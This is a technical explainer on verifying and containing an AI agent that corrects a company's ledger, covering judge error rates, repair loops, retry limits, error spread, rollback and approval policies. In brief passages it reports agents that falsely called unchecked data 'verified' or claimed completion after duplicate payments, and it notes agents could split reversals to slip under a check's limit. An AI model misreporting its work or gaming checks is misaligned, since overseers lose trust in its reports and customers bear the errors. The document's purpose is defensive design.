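Iyengar also turned the formula into a planning method called SPLIT. A team labels a small pilot sample, which SPLIT uses to estimate how difficulty varies and how the check errs. It then chooses how many attempts to allow, which models should make them and how much checking to do within a fixed budget. On tasks outside the pilot, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Each fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model", lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. SPLIT's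 losses were 1.2 to 4.8 times as large when it treated errors as independent.

One of these results shows that how strict a check should be depends on how many attempts the agent gets. When an agent had a single attempt at each software bug, submitting only the fixes that an LLM judge scored at 0.5 or higher lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good fixes and the agent couldn't try again. SPLIT therefore used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The ledger company should still check when the agent has only one attempt. The experiment counted a wrong fix the same as no fix, but a wrong ledger entry does much more harm than a delayed correction.

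The formula is exact only if the attempts at a given task are independent. Agents often produce near-copies of an earlier answer, and Iyengar doesn't model this. The pilot also has to use the agent that the company will deploy. When the pilot consisted of a few old systems, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer ones.

### Asking the judge several times

A company worried that its judge gives different verdicts on the same input might call it nine times and follow the majority. Whether this helps depends on how the judge's false acceptances are distributed.

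Suppose the ledger judge has a 5% chance of accepting any wrong correction, independently on each call. A single call per correction would then accept about 20 of the day's 400 wrong corrections, and a majority vote of nine calls would accept almost none. Now suppose the judge accepts 25 of the 400 80% of the time because they look convincing, and never accepts the others. A single call would still accept about 20 a day, but the majority vote would accept 98% of the convincing ones, or 24 to 25 a day.

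The majority also accepts more of the right corrections, so the ceiling could move either way. With *F*ₖ for the share of wrong attempts that a majority of *k* calls accepts, and *T*ₖ for the share of right ones, Iyengar proves that extra calls lower the ceiling exactly when

*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁

Voting does harm if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In the example with the 25 convincing corrections, it multiplies false acceptances by about 1.2 and true ones by about 1.02, so the ceiling falls.

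Real judges fall on both sides of this line. Iyengar compared a single LLM judge call with the majority vote of nine calls, picking one of eight judges at random for each call. On 500 mathematics problems, voting raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and raised the rate for right answers by a factor of only 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though its average barely moved and the final success rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. A third of all the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting could correct little.

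On graduate-level science questions, nine calls to the judge cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, this added 4.8 points to the success rate. A team can test whether extra calls would help by running its judge several times on corrections known to be wrong. If the verdicts on each correction are mostly unanimous, extra calls waste money. If most calls accept some of the wrong corrections, voting may let more of them through.

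### Why stronger agents get more errors past the same check

Iyengar compared wrong programs from 17 models on the same programming tasks. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, one of the weakest models, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, one of the strongest. The rank correlation between model ability and false acceptance rate was 0.97, and it was almost the same for ten models on another set of tasks. All of these models are old now, but the pattern held over a wide range of ability.

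As with the upgraded ledger agent in the previous section, this is probably because a strong model makes few obvious mistakes, so a larger share of its mistakes are in unusual cases that the tests don't cover.

This result is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues that weak models have a higher share of wrong programs among those that pass. They measured how many of the passing programs were wrong, whereas this result measures how many of the wrong programs passed. Suppose a weak model gets 8,000 of 10,000 programs wrong and the tests accept 1.5% of those, while a strong one gets 1,000 wrong and the tests accept 31%. If the tests accept every correct program, 120 of the weak model's 2,120 accepted programs are wrong (5.7%), compared with 310 of the strong model's 9,310 (3.3%).

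When a check gives a score, resetting its threshold for each model is a partial remedy. Nineteen reward models (models trained to score answers) rated the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had given the larger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike. A fixed rule has no threshold to reset, so the ledger company may need to add rules when it upgrades its agent.

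### Repairing the rejected draft

Most agents don't start again after a rejection. They revise what they have, which makes each draft depend on the one before. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe such a loop with four probabilities. Two of them are the check's false acceptance and false rejection rates. The other two describe the repair:

- α is the chance that a repair turns a wrong draft into a right one.
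- β is the chance that a repair turns a right draft into a wrong one.

If *b* is the probability that a draft is right, one more repair changes that probability by

(1 − *b*)α − *b*β

The first term is the expected gain from fixing a wrong draft, and the second is the expected loss from spoiling a right one. The two are equal when *b* is α/(α + β), so a repair helps on average when *b* is below that value and does harm when it is above.

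Suppose that when the ledger agent attempts repairs, it fixes half of the wrong corrections and spoils 5% of the right ones, so α is 0.5 and β is 0.05. The boundary is then 0.5/0.55, or 91%. Before the check runs, 96% of the agent's corrections are right, so repairing all 10,000 would lower the share to 93%. Only 34% of the 572 corrections that the check rejects are right, and repairing all 572 raises that share to 65%.

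The check's verdict determines which side of the boundary a draft is probably on, although the boundary itself doesn't depend on the check's error rates. In the ledger example, a rejection lowers the probability that a correction is right from 96% to 34%, well below the boundary. A judge that accepted and rejected at random would leave that probability at 96%, so the repairs it triggered would do more harm than good.

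False rejections also matter more in repair than in fresh attempts. If the agent starts afresh after the check rejects a right correction, the correction usually passes on the next attempt, and the company loses only some computing time. In repair, the agent changes the rejected correction, and about 10 of the 192 right corrections rejected each day become wrong. If the agent keeps repairing until the check accepts, with up to ten attempts in all and a fresh judgment each time, about 39 wrong corrections enter the ledger each day. That is nearly twice as many as without a loop, though far fewer than the 160 that pass if the agent never learns from a rejection.

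Wu and colleagues built a stopping rule called VRR-Stop on this model. It collects eight verdicts on each draft from an LLM judge, uses them to update the probability that the draft is right, and repairs the draft only if that probability is below the boundary. They tested the rule mainly on school-level mathematics problems, with small models from 2024 or earlier. In most of the tests, they altered a number or condition in the repairing model's copy of the problem but gave the judge the original.

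In one example, a problem mentioned a charge for every 10 minutes, and the model correctly answered $75. The judge accepted this answer in only four of its eight verdicts. The model then "repaired" the answer using a copy of the problem that said 17 minutes and got $40, which the judge accepted in six of eight verdicts.

The table shows the share of final answers that were correct under four policies. Under "Five repairs", the model revised every answer five times, regardless of the judge's verdict. "Guard" keeps the earlier answer unless a revised one gets at least five more of the eight votes.

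| Model and problems | α | β | Boundary | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, unaltered | 0.42 | 0.02 | 95% | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered | 0.32 | 0.79 | 29% | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B, altered | 0.01 | 0.86 | 2% | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered | 0.05 | 0.94 | 5% | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

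VRR-Stop's headline gain of 60.6 points over always repairing five times comes from the second row and is due in large part to the sabotage. Compared with no repair, VRR-Stop gained 2.2 points there, which could be chance. With unaltered problems, repairing everything five times did best. The study therefore shows that results depend heavily on β, and that β can be very large when the agent repairs from bad information, but it doesn't show that repair is usually harmful. A ledger agent could face this problem if its copy of the processor's file were incomplete and the check read the full one.

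### When the stopping rule misreads its own check

In the last row of the table, VRR-Stop lowered the model's accuracy from 80% to 22% because the judge's verdicts contained almost no information about which answers were right. The judge accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones.

VRR-Stop estimates the judge's error rates without labels, though it learns α and β from up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts from before and after repair. To estimate the error rates, it assumes that right and wrong drafts typically receive different numbers of acceptances, and looks for the pair of rates that best fits the counts. If the judge accepts right and wrong drafts about equally often, many pairs fit almost equally well, and the method may choose one that is badly wrong. For the Llama judge, it estimated a false rejection rate of 7.7%, when the true rate was 60.9%. The rule therefore treated most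 rejections as strong evidence of a wrong answer and sent right answers for repair, which spoiled 94% of them.

More data made this worse. With 120 drafts the estimate had been 27%, and it fell to 7.7% with 300. Large errors in the estimates did little harm when the judge could tell right from wrong reasonably well, because they seldom changed the decision to repair or stop. Wu and colleagues measure this ability as

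*J* = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate)

A perfect check has a *J* of 1, and a check that accepts at random has a *J* of 0. In simulations, the rule chose the wrong action 18.3% of the time when *J* was at most 0.15 and the draft was close to the boundary. When *J* was above 0.4 or the draft was far from the boundary, it chose the wrong action 1.4% of the time. With the Llama judge, whose *J* was 0.03, the rule still chose the wrong action even though the draft was far from the boundary.

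The remedy is to label some drafts as right or wrong and compare how often the check accepts each kind. If the two rates barely differ, Wu and colleagues recommend the guard rule, which needs no estimates. In all seven of their settings, its results were at worst about two points below those with no repair.

A check can have a high overall *J* and still fail to distinguish right corrections from wrong ones within a particular class. The invented ledger check's *J* of 0.93 therefore doesn't show that it is safe for every class. Check B from the earlier comparison accepts every stale exchange rate, and its *J* for foreign payments with stale rates is about zero. For those payments, the loop would repair right corrections and leave the wrong ones unchanged.

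### What to tell the agent after a rejection

How often a repair succeeds depends partly on what the agent learns from the rejection. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested the least information a check can give. They built 280 series of 20 consecutive programming requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked through each series, starting each new request from the code they had left after the last one. Hidden tests checked the work after each request, but in the main experiment the agents did not see the results.

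On average, the agents finished 51% of the series with code that passed every test. When the researchers told them only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the code, the average rose to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across agents, and was clearly more than chance for seven of the ten. With the message, the agents repaired between 28% and 60% of newly failing tests during the next request, compared with between 8% and 30% without it. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help.

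Repeatedly telling the agent only that its work had failed soon stopped helping. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one such message and between 54% and 59% after eight. No round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. Telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of the basic message. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that an agent told only that it failed looks for the error using its existing assumptions about its work, while the name of a failing test contradicts those assumptions.

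The repairs caused a 3 to 9 point rise in the share of series in which an agent broke a previously passing test. This is a reason to rerun the whole check after each repair, including the conditions on data that must stay unchanged, rather than only the part that failed.

The study also measured how often agents break correct work. The researchers randomly rejected some correct submissions from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and asked for a repair. The work still passed after the repair in about 98% of cases, so β was roughly 0.02. If α is 0.3, the result for a single bare message, the boundary would be about 94%. This estimate is rough because α and β come from different experiments, but it suggests that a current agent with sound information can safely attempt a repair after most rejections. False alarms still add up over a long series. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the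 completion rate by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the feedback.

These results come from hidden tests that the researchers had validated. An LLM reviewer would have given the agents much worse feedback. Cuadron and Gupta asked all ten models to review finished work, half of it wrong. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. All ten had a *J* of 0.15 or less, the range in which VRR-Stop was most likely to choose the wrong action.

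For the ledger, a useful rejection would contain a fact about the data, such as "the processor's file of 4 May contains a second payment of $120". It should reveal as little as possible about the rule, because an agent that knows about the $500 limit, for instance, can split a larger reversal in two to stay under it.

### Setting a limit on attempts

The repair boundary doesn't determine when the loop should stop repairing a draft that the check keeps rejecting. Each rejection makes it more likely that the draft is wrong, so another repair seems worthwhile whenever α is above zero. In practice, α falls because the errors that remain after three failed repairs are mostly ones the agent can't fix. Wu and colleagues assume that α and β stay constant for a while and add a fixed limit of five repairs.

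A company can set its own retry limit from records of past loops. Accountants review a sample of the corrections that the check accepted at each attempt and label them right or wrong. If 2% of those accepted at the second attempt are wrong, and 30% at the fourth, the loop should stop after the second or third attempt. The overall error rate wouldn't show this increase, because so few corrections reach the fourth attempt.

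The limit has to apply to the underlying discrepancy, such as the two $120 payments, not the session. Suppose the company allows three attempts per session and starts a new session every morning. If the agent always gets a discrepancy wrong, it makes three more wrong corrections each day. If the check has an independent 5% chance of accepting each one, there is a 79% chance that it has accepted at least one by the end of the tenth day.

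Stopping early when the agent makes no progress prevents useless or dangerous attempts. The simplest sign of being stuck is a draft that the check has already judged. The commit program can recognise the draft by its fingerprint and return the old verdict without running the judge again. The fingerprint used for this should cover only the customer, the payment and the amount, so that the agent can't get a new verdict on the same correction by rewording its explanation. This change alone keeps wrong entries at 20 a day instead of letting them rise to 160, as the first table shows. However, the 192 right corrections the check rejected stay rejected until a person looks at them. The old verdict should lapse when the evidence changes, for instance when the processor sends a new file.

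An agent can alternate between two drafts, or satisfy one failed condition by breaking another. The repair loop can detect both by saving the list of failed conditions from every attempt. If the list hasn't become shorter after two repairs, or it matches an earlier one, a person should be given the drafts and the reasons each was rejected, and take over.

### Loops that never end

All of these limits are useless if the program can keep running without reaching them. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for such cases in published agent software. They define an infinite agentic loop as a path through the program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agent actions with no effective limit. Such a loop can run up a large bill, make a service unresponsive, or repeat the same external action many times.

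The common toolkits for building agents let developers limit the number of steps, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave these limits out, set them wrongly, or attach them to a part of the program that doesn't contain the loop. In one of their examples, from a project called Bisheng, a loop calls a language model and continues for as long as the model requests another tool. Whenever the model requests a web search, the code adds the request to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The code contains a break command, but it ends only a smaller loop inside the main one. Nothing guarantees that the model will stop requesting tools, so the main loop may never end.

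The researchers wrote a program that traces these paths in source code without running it, and applied it to 6,549 public agent projects. It reported 74 possible endless loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. That is fewer than 1% of the projects, but the problem may be more common because the study doesn't establish how many such loops the program missed. The count also excludes loops that have a limit but waste every attempt, and loops in which the agent keeps acting without making progress, because neither is visible in the code.

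A condition that depends on the model's output, such as "continue until the agent says it has finished", therefore doesn't count as a limit. The ledger company should keep the count of attempts in the commit program, where the agent can't reset it, and limit time and spending for the whole run. An engineer can test both limits on a copy of the ledger, using a check that rejects everything. The loop should stop at the limit, post nothing, and hand the draft to a person.

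## How wrong changes spread through live data, and how to limit and reverse them

A limit on attempts stops the loop, but by then some wrong corrections have already passed the check. In the invented ledger example, about 20 a day enter the ledger on a single pass. The damage depends on who reads them, how soon someone finds them, and whether anyone can still undo their effects.

### What one wrong correction does after the commit

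Take the correction that removed a real $120 payment because the processor reported it a day late. That evening, the billing run reads the customer's balance, adds a $15 late fee and sends a reminder. The fee is a second wrong entry, although the billing program calculated it correctly from the incorrect balance.

The next morning's file lists the late payment. If the agent books it as a new payment, the balance recovers, but the fee stays and the reminder has already gone out. The agent may instead look up the account's history, find the correction it wrongly marked "duplicate" yesterday, and ignore the line in the file because it takes that correction as evidence of the same duplicate.

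Months later, accountants may add undisputed old corrections to the verified sample. If the wrong correction is among them, it will be labeled as right. A check that rejects a similar correction will then seem to have made an error, and engineers may loosen the check.

Wrong values can last in an agent's memory, the notes it saves and rereads later. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in the memory of an agent running on the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and 80% of them were still there at the end of the conversation. The planted values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of those wrong answers cited the altered record. Without feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases. The test covered only 20 scenes, and the damage from an error depended on whether the agent had other evidence.

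An error can also remain after the record that introduced it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that saves a faulty rule, follows it in a later task, and then derives a new rule from the record of that task. Deleting the original rule leaves the new one in place, just as restoring the $120 payment leaves the late fee. The paper's evidence that agents do this in practice is only a statistical association.

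### A simple model of spread

Suppose each wrong entry causes *r* further wrong entries the next day, on average, and the check lets through 20 new ones a day. The number of wrong entries that appear on day *t* is then

*n*ₜ = 20 + *r* × *n*ₜ₋₁

If *r* is below 1, the number of wrong entries per day settles at 20/(1 − *r*). For example, at *r* = 0.5, 40 wrong entries appear each day, half of them caused by earlier ones. If *r* is 1 or more, the daily number grows without limit.

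| *r* (invented) | New wrong entries a day, in the long run | Total after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 280 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 344 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 520 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 1,412 |
| 1 | No limit | 2,100 |

Wrong entries vary widely around these averages. If *r* is 0.5 and further errors occur at random, about 61% of wrong entries cause no others, but one in 18 eventually causes at least five. With 20 wrong corrections a day, about one a day would eventually cause five or more further errors.

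*r* depends on how many programs and agents read a wrong entry and how often a reader turns it into another error. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) planted one traceable error among connected agents in 36 tasks. With more connections, more agents repeated the error directly, but the share of exposed agents that adopted it stayed constant. A wrong exchange rate in a shared table, which thousands of calculations may use, is therefore likely to spread much further than a wrong reversal on one customer's account.

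The simple model also assumes that an entry does all its damage the next day, but a wrong balance can keep causing errors until somebody fixes it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors among cooperating agents this way, and compares how fast errors spread with how fast agents correct them. Suppose a wrong ledger entry causes 0.1 others a day. If it lasts five days, it causes 0.5 others. If it lasts 14 days, it causes 1.4, and the errors multiply. With the same check and the same agent, whether the problem grows depends only on how quickly people find and fix mistakes.

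To estimate *r*, the company can sample entries it knows are wrong, trace everything that used them, and count the resulting errors. The share of exposed records that turn out wrong is a different quantity. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou define a similar share for stored rules and warn that it isn't a growth factor, because it doesn't show how many new errors each existing error causes.

### Evidence from 95 failed runs

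Agents constantly reread their own data, which might let them notice a mistake before it spreads. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases of this in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The runs came from two public collections of question-answering and programming tasks.

Separate instances of Claude, a language model, each read one run in full and filled in 38 fields, including where the error that led to the failure entered, where it went, and what evidence contradicted it. For every field that named a step, the instance had to cite a specific place in the record so that a reader could check it.

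In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure showed was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, the error passed through a median of five recorded stages. It usually began as a belief recorded in one agent's plan or notes, reached another agent in a message, and ended in an action.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on it. The agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

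An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, an agent made a new plan but kept the false belief that the old plan was based on.

Restoring the agent's saved state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated the error. Similarly, if engineers restored the ledger agent's session from yesterday but gave it the same incomplete file, it would again propose removing the $120 payment.

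These figures come with several reservations:

- The researchers report no test of whether human annotators would agree with Claude. Claude placed the error within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs, though the human label marked something slightly different, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.
- Nobody reran the agents, so the 35 is a judgment about what would have happened.
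- The sample contains only failures. If an agent noticed contrary evidence and recovered, its run probably succeeded and never entered the sample, so 88% is likely to exaggerate how often agents ignore such evidence.
- No run changed a shared or third-party system. The study therefore can't show how well anyone repairs a change that has already reached live data.

### Exposure is rate times delay

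Exposure is how many live records, or how much value, wrong actions can affect before someone finds and stops them. If the errors don't spread to other records, exposure is the number of wrong entries per day multiplied by the days it takes to find them. For example, if there are 20 wrong corrections a day and each takes 14 days to find, the ledger contains 280 undiscovered errors at any time.

Halving the check's false acceptance rate would reduce this to 140, and so would finding errors after seven days instead of 14. If errors spread, finding them sooner helps more. At *r* = 1, the total is 560 after seven days and 2,100 after 14. A company that has spent months improving its check may gain more from looking at the ledger sooner.

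The company can apply five kinds of control around the commit, and each reduces a different part of the exposure.

| Control (invented ledger example) | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Batch limit: the commit program posts at most 500 corrections an hour | A flood. If a misread file leads to 100,000 wrong reversals, only 1,000 go through in the two hours before someone responds | The usual 20 a day, which fit easily under the limit |
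| Staged release: a new version of the agent starts with 100 corrections, then 1,000 | Damage from a change that makes many corrections wrong | Rare errors, and any that nobody looks for |
| Undo period: the database keeps the old data for 48 hours | Permanent loss of data | Effects on systems that have already read the new data, and errors found later |
| Quarantine: billing can't use a correction until the processor's next two files arrive | Spread, because no other system acts on the correction yet | Errors that the next two files don't reveal |
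| Second check after the commit: a program compares recent corrections with new files every night | The delay before discovery | Errors that the new evidence doesn't reveal |

An undo period protects only against mistakes that are noticed before it ends. Railway now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion. If an error has the same chance of being noticed each day and takes 14 days to notice on average, only about one in seven would be noticed within that time.

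### What staged release can detect

About 0.2% of the corrections that pass the invented check are wrong. The chance that a batch of *n* accepted corrections contains at least one wrong one is

1 − (1 − 0.0021)^*n*

The chance that a first batch contains at least one wrong correction is 19% for a batch of 100 and 88% for a batch of 1,000. If accountants inspect the whole batch but recognise only 60% of wrong corrections, the chance that they find at least one falls to 12% for the batch of 100 and 72% for the batch of 1,000.

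A clean first batch is therefore weak evidence that the agent is working as well as usual, but much stronger evidence that it has no serious fault. If a new version of the agent made 5% of accepted corrections wrong, a batch of 100 would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one error. The CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers had this kind of serious fault, and a small first release would probably have revealed it.

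The company also has to wait long enough between batches for errors to show. If a correction removes a late payment, nobody can recognise the mistake until the processor reports that payment. Posting 100 corrections at nine o'clock and 1,000 at ten would therefore protect only against errors that show within an hour.

### Keeping changes apart until they are safe to use

Some databases can quarantine an agent's changes in a branch, a separate version of the data that the agent can change without affecting production. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes a system in which a program reads production data but writes its results to a branch. The system merges the branch into production in one step, and only if the whole run succeeds, so other programs never read half-finished work. *GitLake* (2026) adds a review stage where a person can inspect the branch and approve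 the merge.

Agents seem to use database branches and rollbacks heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

However, replacing the live ledger with a finished branch would be a mistake, because customers keep paying while the agent works. *Git4Data* (2026) points out that such a swap silently discards everything written to the live table since the branch was created. Its remedy is a three-way merge, which compares the branch and the live table with the version they both started from. The merge keeps changes that don't overlap. If both sides changed the same row, it follows a rule chosen in advance: stop the merge, keep the live row, or keep the branch's row. Stopping is the safest choice for a ledger.

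A branch doesn't make a wrong correction easier to recognise. If the same check is run on the same file before the merge, it will probably produce the same result. Quarantine catches errors only if new evidence arrives during the wait or somebody else reviews the correction. It also delays the 9,408 right corrections, so the company may prefer to post each correction but hold back the reminders and fees that depend on it.

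A second check after the commit avoids that delay. Suppose a nightly comparison with new files finds 80% of the wrong corrections within two days, and the rest still take 14 days to find. Exposure then falls from 280 wrong entries to 88. The study of 95 failed runs gives some support for such a check. In Claude's assessment, an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have found the error in 70 of those runs.

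### Rollback and compensation

A rollback returns data to an earlier state. Compensation leaves the old action in the history and adds a new one that offsets it, such as an entry that restores a wrongly deducted $120. Compensation is usually better for live data, because a rollback can also erase work other people have done since the mistake.

If the company discovers wrong corrections made over two days and restores the ledger from a backup made before then, it removes the 40 wrong corrections but also 18,816 right ones and every purchase and payment recorded in those two days.

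Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, reproduced this problem on a small scale. They had a program edit text files, made later edits of their own, and then tried three ways of undoing the program's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight tests. A more cautious method, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since, left all eight files as they were for a person to resolve. A three-way merge removed the unwanted edit and kept the later work in the four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. It left the other four, where the edits were on the same line, for a person to resolve.

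The same thing happened in a database. The agent's tool created a table, another writer added a row to it, and undoing the agent's change by deleting the table also erased that row. The database looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a comparison with the starting state would have shown a perfect recovery. A test of any undo procedure should therefore include legitimate changes made after the mistake and confirm that they survive.

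Compensation also has limits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that nobody can unsend an email, and that offsetting one agent's action is hard when others are working on the same data. If a clerk has already put the $120 back, a compensating entry adds it again. Like any other change to live data, the entry has to pass the check and use the current balance.

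The company also has to find everything that followed from the mistake. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking each external effect to the records that justified it. Anyone who finds a bad record can then list the effects that need repair. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any rollback mechanism.

For the $120 correction, a complete repair might go like this:

1. Stop posting corrections of the same kind.
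2. List every entry, letter and saved note that used the wrong balance.
3. Put back the payment and cancel the late fee, after checking that nobody has already done so.
4. Tell the customer to ignore the reminder.
5. Correct the agent's notes, remove the correction from the verified sample, and recalculate any error rates that used it.
6. Give the agent and the check the processor's later files, so that they don't make the same mistake tomorrow.

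Teams may overlook the agent's notes because they aren't part of the ledger. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that repairing an agent's stored memory removed more of an error's later effects than repairing only the questions and feedback the error had affected. Repairing both removed nearly all of the later effects.

### Why a restored agent may repeat a payment

Suppose the company later lets its agent send refunds. The agent refunds $120, and then its session crashes. The software restores the session from a copy saved just before the refund. The agent now has no record of the refund, so it prepares it again.

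Banks normally catch repeated requests by their reference number. An ordinary program would send the same number again, but a language model rewrites the request from scratch and may give it a new number. The bank then treats the request as a new transaction. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank. The agent repeated the payment in all ten trials in which the software restored an earlier session, and in none of the ten without a restore.

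A lost connection can cause duplicates even without a restore. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks, most of them with a fault such as a timeout. After a timeout, the action may have happened, may never happen, or may still be on its way. Leading models usually checked whether it had happened before trying again. They duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases when it had already happened, but in 56% when it was still on its way, because they found nothing and tried again. Li proves that no number of checks can solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take.

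The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service carry out each request only once, like the approval numbers in the ledger's database. When every service accepted keys, the share of tasks with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had omitted or changed the key, and none of the 432 repeats that used the original key produced a duplicate. In a test with different tasks, *UndoBench* (2026) found no duplicates in 960 runs when every service rejected repeated requests.

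The commit program should therefore create the key and store it outside the agent's session, where a restore can't erase it. It should base the key on the discrepancy the refund settles, not on the agent's wording. The protection can also expire. *RetryBench* (2026) notes that Stripe's guarantee depends on how long the payment service keeps the keys and on whether the details of the repeated request match the original.

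Blocking duplicates doesn't establish whether the original action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software just after its action took effect. One setup blocked duplicates but didn't check the receiving system's records. It never repeated an action, but in all 100 crashes it couldn't determine whether the action had succeeded. The full setup, which also checked those records, handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as one with no protection. That slowdown would hardly matter for 10,000 corrections a day, but it could for a busier system.

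The company shouldn't rely on the agent to report duplicates. In 90% of Li's tasks with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the work. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it, because the customer was without the money in the meantime.

### Which actions need a person's approval

A person should approve an action beforehand if the company couldn't undo its effects or adequately compensate for them, even if it noticed the mistake immediately. Batch limits, undo periods and later checks all depend on someone still being able to repair the damage.

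Waghmare and Sufi turn this idea into five classes, each with a default policy. The last column applies them to the invented ledger.

| Class | Default policy | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act | Reading a balance |
| Restorable: the old state can come back exactly | Act, then notify someone | Changing a private draft, with the old version saved |
| Compensable: a known action offsets it at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Reversing a payment of up to $500, before any letter goes out |
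| Hard to recover: repair needs a person or an outside process | Ask each time | Changing who can write to the ledger |
| Irreversible | Never act alone | Emailing one customer's records to another |

Under one definition, a change is restorable only if the system saved the complete old state, the agent already has permission to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A backup can't undo a sent email, because deleting the company's copy doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox.

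For the ledger company, the actions that need approval beforehand would include:

- sending customer data, or any message that people will act on, outside the company
- paying money to someone who may not return it
- deleting the only copy of a record, including the backups and logs needed for a repair
- changing permissions, the check or its limits, because a mistake there could disable the controls meant to reveal it

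The company has to classify a command's consequences as well as the command itself. A reversal in the ledger is easy to offset, but it may trigger a customer reminder that can't be withdrawn. Having a person approve all 9,428 accepted corrections a day would be impractical. Holding reminders to the affected customers for two days would prevent most of the harm from late payments, and staff could still offset the reversals. An accountant can offset one wrong reversal in a minute, but 10,000 would take far longer, so the company should allow no more unapproved corrections than its staff could repair.

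An undo command may not restore everything an action changed. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit in git, the version-control program. The method worked in ordinary cases, but when used on a commit that completed a merge, it lost git's record that a merge had been in progress. The company should test each undo procedure on a copy of its own data before relying on it.

People will also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. One of the two researchers rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 of the ratings matched the pair's draft list, and 67 were stricter. When it is unclear whether anyone can reverse an action, the safer default is to ask before acting until a test shows whether it can be reversed.

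If the company asks for approval too often, though, people may stop reading the requests carefully. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, and it would have required 1,904 approvals. Approved budgets for compensable actions would remove many of those requests. In Anthropic's sample of agents' tool calls, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible calls would produce about 80 requests per 10,000 calls, few enough for someone to read each one.
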